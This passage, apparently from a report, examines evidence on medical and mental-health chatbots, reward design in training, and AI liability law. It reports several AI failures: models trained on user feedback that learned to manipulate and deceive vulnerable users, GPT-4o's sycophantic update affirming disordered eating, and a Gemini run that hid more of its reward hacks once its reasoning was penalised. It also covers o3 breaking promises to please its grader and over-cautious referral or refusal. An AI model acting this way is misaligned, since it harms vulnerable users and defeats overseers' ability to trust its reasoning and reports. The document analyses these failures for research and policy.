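AI Consult advises trained clinicians. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether chatbots help people without medical training decide what to do. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they suspected and choose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best response to each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

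Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. They also gave each model the full scenario and asked it the same questions directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition when talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
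| Chose the best response when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using these models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the best response in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the best response about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

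Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important details. When a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answer. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one reply correctly recommended emergency care and the other advised lying down in a dark room.

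A test that gives a model all the facts shows whether it can reason from them, but a patient may not know which facts are important. Doctors are trained to ask for these facts, so under a process standard, a chatbot that fails to ask shares responsibility for the missing information. It is less clearly at fault if it gives good advice and the patient ignores it.

Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the participant. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, but they had difficulty with different scenarios than real people did. Many newer tests of AI therapists and crisis support rely on simulated users, so their results may not apply to real conversations either.

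Nobody in the study was actually ill, so it measured decisions and not health outcomes. Participants took part between August and October 2024, and models have become much more capable since. Current models may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues caution that better scores on medical tests need not lead to better results with real users.

### Therabot and the staff behind it

The best-known trial of an AI therapist had a more encouraging result. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025), tested Therabot, a chatbot built by Dartmouth College researchers using expert-written therapy dialogues. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either use Therabot (106 people) or join a waiting list (104).

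According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), average symptoms fell by 51 per cent among Therabot users with depression and 31 per cent among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19 per cent in the eating disorder group. In all three groups, symptoms fell significantly more than among people on the waiting list.

Those percentages compare users with how they felt at the start, so they overstate Therabot's effect. People often join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many improve without treatment. If the average depression score fell from 16 to 8 with the chatbot and from 16 to 13 on the waiting list, users' scores would have halved, but access to the chatbot would account for only 5 of the 8 points.

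Comparing a treatment with a waiting list also can't show which part of the treatment helped. People using Therabot had daily prompts, attention and a reason to expect improvement, while people on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing. Heinz and colleagues recommend that future trials give the control group some other activity and compare Therabot with a similar amount of human therapy.

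Staff also monitored the chatbot during the trial. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. That is 28 interventions for 106 people, or about 264,000 for a million users at the same rate. The trial therefore tested the chatbot together with human monitoring, and its results may not apply to an app that nobody monitors. Michael Heinz, who led the study, told Dartmouth that no generative AI system was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

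Audits of AI counselling have found replies that break professional norms, while this trial found that symptoms improved. Both findings can be true of the same chatbot, because most users might feel better while a few receive replies that put them in danger. An average symptom score would not reveal this.

### Later trials, mostly of older models

*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a later trial that gave its control group an activity and followed people for longer. Researchers randomly assigned 400 people from ethnic minorities in the United States, who were pregnant or had a young baby, to receive either a maternal health chatbot or a children's book each month. After a year, the groups did not differ significantly in anxiety or depression. Anxiety differed by 0.10 points on a 21-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.96, which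 makes a large benefit unlikely. This does not contradict the Therabot result, because the chatbot was not designed as therapy and participants did not need to have a mental health condition.

Other recent studies offer limited evidence because they are small or lack a comparison group. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 adults who used a chatbot built for mental health, but had no control group to show how they would have fared without it. Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs in Patients*, randomly assigned 45 South Korean dialysis patients to a personalised chatbot, a general one or ordinary care. Patients who used the personalised chatbot had fewer unmet needs for information about diet and medicines than those who used the general one, but did not do significantly better than those who received ordinary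 care.

In a study with no comparison group, Google tested its medical chatbot, AMIE, with 98 patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic. In more than half of cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the one doctors eventually confirmed, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, but corrected or added to as many as six.

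Trials take so long that developers have usually replaced the tested model by the time the results come out. Hwang and Lee's trial came out in November 2026 but used GPT-4o, which Bean and colleagues had tested two years earlier. *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes*, a planned trial of ChatGPT-5 with 1,000 critical care patients, had not started recruiting by May 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time, not a fixed estimate of what AI can do.

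### What trials can show about rare harm

In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. Reviewers attributed none of these events to AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such rare events could require more than 100,000 patients, and decided not to extend the trial.

If none of n people suffers a particular harm, the true rate is probably below 3/n, because a higher rate would produce at least one case more than 95 per cent of the time. Under this "rule of three", the limit for the 4,693 patients in the AI group is about one in 1,560. Penda has around 400,000 visits a year, so the trial could not rule out serious harm to about 250 patients a year if every clinician used the tool. For the 98 people who talked to AMIE, the limit on conversations that need stopping is about one in 33.

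Ben's death was a much rarer kind of event. To rule out a death rate of ten in a million, a trial would need 300,000 users and no deaths. This assumes that someone can tell which deaths the AI caused. A reviewer would probably have called Ben's death unrelated because the advice looked sound.

Trials can also miss rare harm because researchers take precautions against it. The Kenyan trial excluded patients who needed emergency treatment straight away. Therabot's staff and AMIE's physicians were there to prevent harm that an unsupervised chatbot might cause. The results are therefore a poor guide to the risks of using the same systems without these precautions.

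Reviewing individual cases can suggest what causes harm, but not how often it happens. During the first Penda study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who did not have access to AI Consult. The tool was running in the background for comparison, hidden from the clinician, and had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. Korom and colleagues concluded that following the alerts might have prevented the death. That is plausible, but the reviewers knew that the patient had died, and about 40 per cent of visits in the group without AI Consult ended with a red alert unresolved.

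A company with millions of users could randomly give them different versions of its assistant, but it would still have to follow up with those users. Penda's routine calls reached only about 38 per cent of patients in the first study. In the later trial, research assistants kept calling until they got through, and lost touch with fewer than 1 per cent of patients.

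## Training experiments that reward process or outcome

Developers train a model by scoring its replies and making the high-scoring kinds more common. They therefore apply a standard much earlier and far more often than courts, which judge advice after someone has followed it. A flaw in the developers' standard can affect the advice that millions of people receive.

### How a score changes a model

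Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it on examples of good replies. Most developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to write more replies like those that scored well. The grader may be a person, a program or another model, and its score is called the reward.

In a widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several replies to the same message, and each reply receives a reward. Training then makes replies with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely.

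The table applies this to the four replies to the man with chest pain. It starts with their scores on the invented rubric, then deducts 10 of the 25 points from any reply that doesn't tell him to call an ambulance.

| Reply | Score | Difference from average | Score with the deduction | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 | +0.44 | 1.00 | +0.54 |
| Short | 0.64 | +0.08 | 0.64 | +0.18 |
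| Delaying | 0.60 | +0.04 | 0.20 | −0.26 |
| Careless | 0 | −0.56 | 0 | −0.46 |

Under the original rubric, training would make the delaying reply slightly more common, even though that reply tells a man who may be having a heart attack to wait until morning. This would change only once the model wrote the full reply often enough to raise the average score. The deduction corrects the problem from the start.

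### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A process reward scores the steps a model takes, and an outcome reward scores the final result. Researchers first compared the two on mathematics. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes. The answer, 1/4, is correct, but the method is invalid. The model still earns full marks under an outcome reward, just as careless advice meets an outcome standard if the patient recovers.

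In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues found that outcome feedback produced correct final answers with less labelling than process feedback, but that sound reasoning also required process feedback or something that approximated it. They recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback in most other cases.

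In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained verifiers, models that judge solutions written by another model. One verifier learned from people's judgements of each step in the training solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over outcome-based training at about 8 per cent, and notes that the labels took a lot of costly human work.

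Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which only the type of feedback differed. They replaced the human labellers with a large verifier and trained new verifiers on its ratings of each step, its ratings of whole solutions, or a simple check of the final answer. Step-by-step feedback worked best at every amount of data they tried. Rating whole solutions came second and checking the answer came last, probably because an answer check also rewards solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps, like the one that crossed out the sixes.

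Outcome rewards then succeeded with DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, which learned to reason largely through rewards for correct final answers in mathematics and programming. Other developers trained reasoning models in similar ways. A computer can check such answers with very little computation, so a developer can train a model on a huge number of attempts. Crossing out matching digits to simplify a fraction occasionally gives the right answer, but it fails on most fractions, so over enough problems sound methods earn more reward.

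*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from process, "up to polynomial factors" in the number of steps. Those factors can still be large. For example, if the data needed grew with the square of the number of steps, and each therapy session counted as one step, a course of twelve sessions would need 144 times as much data as a single session. The proof also assumes that the training data cover the relevant choices well enough, but medical records mostly cover what clinicians already do.

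The same paper shows how a developer who can check answers or run the task many times from any point could derive process rewards from outcomes. For example, a model could finish a half-written solution a hundred times without a particular step and a hundred times with it. If the step raised the number of correct answers from 40 to 70, its reward would be 0.3. This can't be done for a single patient, because nobody can replay Ben's illness from the moment the assistant might have asked about his pulse. Clinical trials, which test one question at a time, are the closest equivalent in medicine.

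Training a chatbot directly on patients' health outcomes would also mean giving some patients bad advice. Suppose that 2.5 per cent of people with crushing chest pain die if the chatbot tells them it is indigestion, and 0.5 per cent die if it tells them to call an ambulance. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a developer would need about 580 people per reply to detect the difference reliably. About 14 of those told they had indigestion would die, whereas a physician could reject that reply just by reading it.

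### Approval as a substitute for health

User approval is a poor measure of health. In the Kenyan clinics, for example, patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if their prescriptions were inappropriate. Approval is still a tempting outcome reward because developers can learn within seconds whether users liked a reply, but seldom learn whether they got better.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users in several everyday settings, including therapy. The models reliably learned extreme ways to win approval, including manipulation and deception. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

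Such behaviour is easy to miss. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none that involve them (0.98⁵⁰). Average ratings would hardly reveal it either. If manipulation raised approval among vulnerable users from 40 to 90 per cent, overall approval would rise by only one percentage point, and a developer would probably see that as an improvement. Further safety training and filtering by another model helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

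The models are now old, and simulated users can behave quite unlike real ones. But something milder soon happened in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

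*The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a Bloomberg test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". Someone with an eating disorder might have rated that reply highly.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI made several changes at once, so the episode can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, but it fits what Williams and Carroll found in a more controlled setting. Ratings could still be useful alongside stronger evidence of benefit. For instance, a sudden fall in approval might reveal that a new version had become rude.

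### Training on medical rubrics

A developer can avoid this dependence on approval by rewarding replies that meet expert criteria. Developers can train a model with the same rubrics they use to test it, and a grader can apply them to millions of replies without waiting for outcomes. Rewarding good conduct may help beyond the cases used in training. When researchers rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations, some about health, it did better than a model trained with the same amount of computing on more than 80 per cent of over 50 separate tests.

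A rubric that works well as a test can still fail as a reward, because training reinforces whatever scores well. GPT-4.1, the HealthBench grader, passed 55 per cent of the replies in which two physicians had both found a factual error. If training removed every error GPT-4.1 could detect and left the others alone, the measured error rate would fall to zero, but patients would still receive 55 of every 100 original errors. Training could also add errors that the grader misses if they came with something it rewards.

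A model can also pick up habits that no criterion mentions. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation is:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, s) / w̄

Here s measures the trait in a reply, w is the factor by which training changes that reply's share of all replies, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance Cov(w, s) is positive if replies with more of the trait tend to gain share. In a simple simulation with a fixed set of possible actions, traits positively correlated with reward became more common and traits negatively correlated with it became rarer, even though the reward function did not change.

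Reply length is a likely example in medicine. Suppose half of a model's replies are long and score 0.6 on average, while the other half are short and score 0.5, only because extra sentences meet extra criteria. If training multiplies each reply's share in proportion to its score, the share of long replies rises in the first round by the covariance between being long and the score (0.025) divided by the average score (0.55), which is 4.5 percentage points. After ten rounds, 86 per cent of replies are long. This happens even though nobody has decided that long replies are better for patients, and a frightened person may miss the most important sentence in a long reply.

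Specific criteria can also train a model to make empty gestures. The careless reply to the man with chest pain earned 4 points for asking whether he was breathless, although the question came after a diagnosis of indigestion. A better criterion would give points only if the advice depended on his answer, but the grader would then have to follow the whole conversation.

### Defensive advice

The evidence on defensive medicine is a reason to expect similar behaviour from AI. If a developer penalises a model for missing emergencies but never for causing needless alarm, the model can avoid penalties by sending everyone to a doctor.

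The size of the penalties determines when this pays. Let m be the penalty for missing an emergency, c the penalty for a needless referral, and p the probability of an emergency. Referring someone costs (1 − p)c on average and reassuring them costs pm, so referral scores better whenever:

p > c / (c + m)

If the penalty is 10 points for a missed emergency and 1 point for a needless referral, the model scores best by referring anyone whose risk is above about 9 per cent. That threshold is far too high for chest pain, because the model would not refer a man with a 5 per cent chance of a heart attack. If the penalty for a needless referral is cut to 0.1 points, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent. If there is no penalty for needless referrals, the model scores best by referring everybody.

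For people with Ana's and Ben's symptoms, the risk of death was ten in a million. Sending a million of them to an emergency department at $1,000 a visit would cost $1 billion and save at most ten lives, or at least $100 million per life. Even a tiny penalty for needless referral would make reassurance score higher than referral. But no single pair of penalties suits both a sore throat and crushing chest pain, because the harm from a mistake depends on the illness. Rubrics written for each conversation can account for this difference in a way that a general safety rule usually can't.

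Refusal can work in the same way. A rubric that lists only things to avoid gives a perfect score to "I can't give medical advice". HealthBench discourages this by giving points for useful content, so a refusal to the man with chest pain would score zero. But HealthBench also raises negative scores to zero, so the reply that told him he had indigestion would score zero too. Training on these scores would not favor an unhelpful refusal over dangerous reassurance. Developers who train on such rubrics would do better to keep the negative scores.

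There is little evidence about how common defensive advice is. The audit by Iftikhar and colleagues included a refusal that a psychologist called abandonment. Experts in Kenya approved of most of AI Consult's red alerts. Neither study compared a model before and after training on a process standard, so neither can show whether the standard made it more cautious.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on rubrics that differ only in whether they penalise needless referral. Researchers would then count how many emergencies each copy missed and how many healthy people it sent to hospital. They would need both counts because the more defensive copy would look better if they counted only missed emergencies.

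### The process a model writes down

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer who rewards good reasoning there and penalises bad reasoning, hoping to improve the model's process, would be training the model's account of what it does. That account can differ from what the model actually does.

In October 2026, Google described an accidental example, a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended, for example, by writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't work.

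Cheng (2026) quotes the details from the accompanying safety report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

These are relative changes, so it helps to start with 100 hacks and assume that hacks increased as fast as the signs of them.

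| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Someone who relied on the model's written reasoning would think it had largely stopped cheating, when it was cheating more and had about four times as many unmentioned hacks. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change in wording. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

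Human clinicians' notes can also differ from the care they give. Kenyan officers with AI Consult wrote much better notes but hardly changed their prescribing. If a developer rewarded a chatbot for writing that it had considered a heart attack, it might learn to write that every time without changing its advice. It would be safer to reward what the chatbot does, such as asking about breathlessness and changing its advice when the answer is yes. Reviewers could still read its reasoning, which is more likely to be informative if nobody has trained it to look good.

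### Learning to please the grader

Besides picking up habits that score well, a model may learn to work out what its grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and compares it to an earlier failure in medical AI, in which software for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. The software's results looked good as long as the hospital was a reliable clue to whether a patient had pneumonia.

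Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that acts to earn its grader's approval behaves just like one that acts to help whenever the grader rewards helping. To separate these two cases, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and company leaders who preferred honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

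They repeated this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. It kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so it was not simply less honest. The early version wasn't especially honest either, as it had broken its promise much more often before it learned from either set of documents. Across 14 programming tests, o3 also sided more with the grader as training went on, even on trivial choices such as which quotation marks to use.

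In a separate experiment, training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. This suggests that a poor reward can teach a model one bad habit and may also teach it to look for what the grader will accept.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The models and their training differ, so both results could be correct, and reinforcement learning may not always produce a reward-seeker.

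*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

Suppose a developer can run 1,000 rounds of training. If every round concerns chest pain, all 1,000 can reinforce a habit such as telling people to call an ambulance. If the rounds are divided evenly among 100 different problems, only 10 can reinforce each specific habit, but all 1,000 can reinforce working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. A care chatbot needs varied training because people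 bring it many different problems, so a developer can't avoid this risk just by training on fewer of them.

Both predictions describe general tendencies. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as far from certain that reward-seeking and similar motives will arise, partly because some training techniques can help models with better motives score just as well.

None of these experiments tested a model in a care role, but they give a reason to be careful with high scores on medical tests. Two chatbots might both tell a suicidal user to call a crisis line, one because the user is in danger and the other because graders reward it. They would score the same on a rubric, but they could behave differently with a user who had asked not to hear about crisis lines if the second chatbot started seeking that user's approval instead. Reviewing real conversations as well as test ones would help.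 So would changing what the model believes about its grader, which Højmark and colleagues did.

### Judgement where instructions run out

One response to the problems with detailed criteria is to rely on them less. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the document's detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

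According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant professional norms, and minimising harm includes considering foreseeable consequences. Both are close to a process standard. The first resembles malpractice law, which compares a professional with competent colleagues, and the second resembles the ordinary negligence standard.

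In the Model Spec, OpenAI also says that when training its models it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does not benefit them. That rules out the crudest proxies for health, but OpenAI must still decide how to measure benefit. A companion chatbot that someone talks to for three hours a night could be relieving their loneliness or making it worse.

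Judgement could help in cases like that of the 87-year-old woman whose doctor rightly departed from the guidelines. But a developer who trains a model to use judgement still has to decide which replies show it. If physicians or another model score the replies, the trained model can learn the scorers' preferences and blind spots, just as it would learn the flaws in a rubric. Broad values also make it harder for an outsider to show that a particular reply broke the rules.

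OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow its updated Model Spec and says it is exploring training methods to help them internalise the document's principles, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the document's examples will teach enough, because many of the new ones have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once and so don't show what to do when good reasons conflict. An example about crushing chest pain would have that weakness, because every value in the document supports calling an ambulance. A harder example would involve a patient who understands the danger, has refused to go to hospital, and asks the chatbot how to manage the pain at home.

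## Laws and lawsuits on AI in care

Developers choose which replies to reward in training, but legislators and courts can make some kinds of replies expensive for them. Some current rules require companies to follow a particular process. Others restrict who may provide care, or make a company pay when a defective product injures someone. Courts have decided very few cases about AI in care under any of these rules.

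### Utah's defence for companies with a written policy

Utah has given suppliers of mental health chatbots something like the safe harbour that Maine once gave doctors. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), usually called HB 452, took effect in May 2025. It applies to generative AI that holds conversations like those between a client and a licensed therapist, if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help someone manage a mental health condition. The law doesn't cover apps that only play scripted meditations, but it might cover a general assistant, depending on what a reasonable person would believe the assistant can do.

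According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, the law drew on the first agreement under Utah's regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try out AI products under adjusted rules. That agreement concerned a mental health chatbot for students.

To use the defence, a supplier must write a policy, file it with the state and show that it was following every requirement of the policy at the time of the alleged violation. It must also keep documents on the underlying models, the training data and its efforts to keep the chatbot safe. The policy has to describe 15 procedures. Among other things, the supplier must explain how it:

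- involves licensed therapists in developing and reviewing the chatbot
- monitors the chatbot in line with clinical best practice
- lets users report harmful conversations
- responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm
- puts users' mental health and safety ahead of engagement and profit.

All of these concern process, or what Donabedian called structure. Another procedure contains an outcome benchmark. It requires the supplier to test the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that its output poses "no greater risk" to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist.

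No test could literally establish this, because even a huge trial leaves some uncertainty about the difference between two risks. A supplier could instead try to rule out a risk much higher than the therapist's. Suppose 1 per cent of people in therapy come to serious harm within a year and the chatbot's true rate is the same. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the chatbot's rate is below 1.2 per cent, the supplier would need about 39,000 people in each group by the sample-size formula used earlier, whereas Therabot's trial had 210 people in total.

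HB 452 doesn't specify the kind of test, so a supplier will probably ask therapists to grade simulated conversations. That would turn the outcome benchmark back into a process standard. The comparison with a therapist also leaves out people who have no therapist. A chatbot that was slightly riskier than therapy but much safer than no help would still miss the benchmark.

Under HB 452, the supplier writes its own policy and must file it, but doesn't need to get it approved. A supplier that promises to have a person review every suicide alert within five minutes loses the defence if one review takes six, so promising to review alerts "promptly" is much safer. The defence therefore gives suppliers a reason to write vague policies, although a court might decide that a very vague one doesn't describe a procedure at all.

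The defence applies only to alleged violations of two subsections of Utah's professional licensing law, which cover unlawful and unprofessional conduct, such as practising without a licence. If an injured user sued for negligence or over a defective product, the policy would not be a defence, though the supplier could offer it as evidence of care. The defence also does not excuse breaches of HB 452's rules on advertising, selling users' data and disclosing that the chatbot is AI, which carry fines of up to $2,500 each. The defence is worded the same in Utah Code's *Mental health chatbots* as in the 2025 bill.

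### Who may offer therapy

Illinois and Nevada also passed laws on AI therapy in 2025, but theirs depend mainly on who provides the care. Under the Illinois Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, only a licensed professional may provide therapy. The professional may use AI for administrative and supporting work, but not to make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada's AB 406 bars companies from offering AI programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. It also bars them from claiming that their AI can provide such care. Penalties can reach $15,000.

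The quality of a conversation doesn't affect whether an app is legal under these rules. An app that worked as well as Therabot would still break the Illinois law if a company sold it to the public as therapy, even if every user got better. A worse chatbot sold as a companion might be lawful, because its supplier doesn't claim to treat anyone. Illinois also exempts peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so a product's legality depends largely on how the company describes it.

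A ban makes more sense if regulators can't yet measure how often a chatbot harms people. To enforce it, they only have to establish that no licensed person was responsible, without grading the chatbot's conversations or tracing its users. But a ban also deprives people whom the chatbot would have helped, and they are as hard to identify as the people it would have harmed.

### What makes a chatbot defective

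People who say a chatbot injured them usually bring product liability claims. In American law these often include strict liability claims, but the claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed for a man who nearly died of blood clots in his lungs, sets out California's two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. It fails the second if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. California's Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states instead require the claimant to show that a reasonable, safer design was available.

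The risk-benefit test applies something like the Hand formula to the product instead of the maker's conduct. If asking people with Ben's symptoms to count their pulse prevents $5 of harm per conversation and the burden is $2.50, an assistant that asks is better designed than one that doesn't. Under *Barker*, a jury may use hindsight to look for "excessive preventable danger", so the design could be defective even if a careful developer had not yet thought of the question. If the burden is $10.50, leaving the question out is the better design, and Ben's family loses even though he died.

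A defect test is roughly a test of whether the product exposes its users to too much danger, which depends on the outcome rate. It is neither a pure process standard, because a careful maker can fail it, nor a pure outcome standard, because a death is not enough to prove a defect. Ben's family would also still have trouble proving causation, since the chance that he died because of the missing question is only one half.

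A company can also be liable for failing to warn. In California, strict liability for this covers dangers that were known or knowable from the science available when the company distributed the product. This rule is much closer to a process standard because it depends on what the company could have known. The claimant must also show that a proper warning would have made a difference, which may be difficult for someone who had ignored months of reminders to see a doctor.

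Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A developer can't escape liability for dangerous advice by saying that the model came up with it. The law doesn't change what counts as careless or defective, and a developer can still argue that the advice didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen the injury, or that someone else was partly at fault.

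### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will apply to products that companies place on the market after that date.

A claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, which matters for chatbots that people use as therapists. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, the needs of the group it is meant for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release.

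The developer usually holds most of the evidence, so the directive gives claimants some help. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant material. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
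- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

The court must also presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. This would help the family of a man who died of a heart attack after a defective chatbot told him his chest pain was indigestion. It would help Ben's family less, because deaths from a rare heart inflammation don't typically follow from leaving out a question about the pulse. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

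The company can also defend itself by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The relevant period includes any time after release when the company still controls the product, so a developer that keeps updating a chatbot can't rely only on what was known at launch.

It is less certain whether the directive covers bad advice. Its recitals, the explanatory text at the start, exclude information from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the previous directive, an Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.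 A developer could argue that a chatbot's replies are also information. A claimant could respond that the chatbot's software produces the advice, whereas the newspaper only had the column printed on it.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's carelessness caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. People who sue a hospital or developer for carelessness must therefore rely on national law, while the revised Product Liability Directive helps those who can show that a product was defective.

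### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on chatbots and product liability came in a lawsuit over a companion chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that Character Technologies' app had drawn him into an intense emotional and sexualised relationship with a chatbot based on a television character, and that the app lacked adequate protections for children. Her claims included negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

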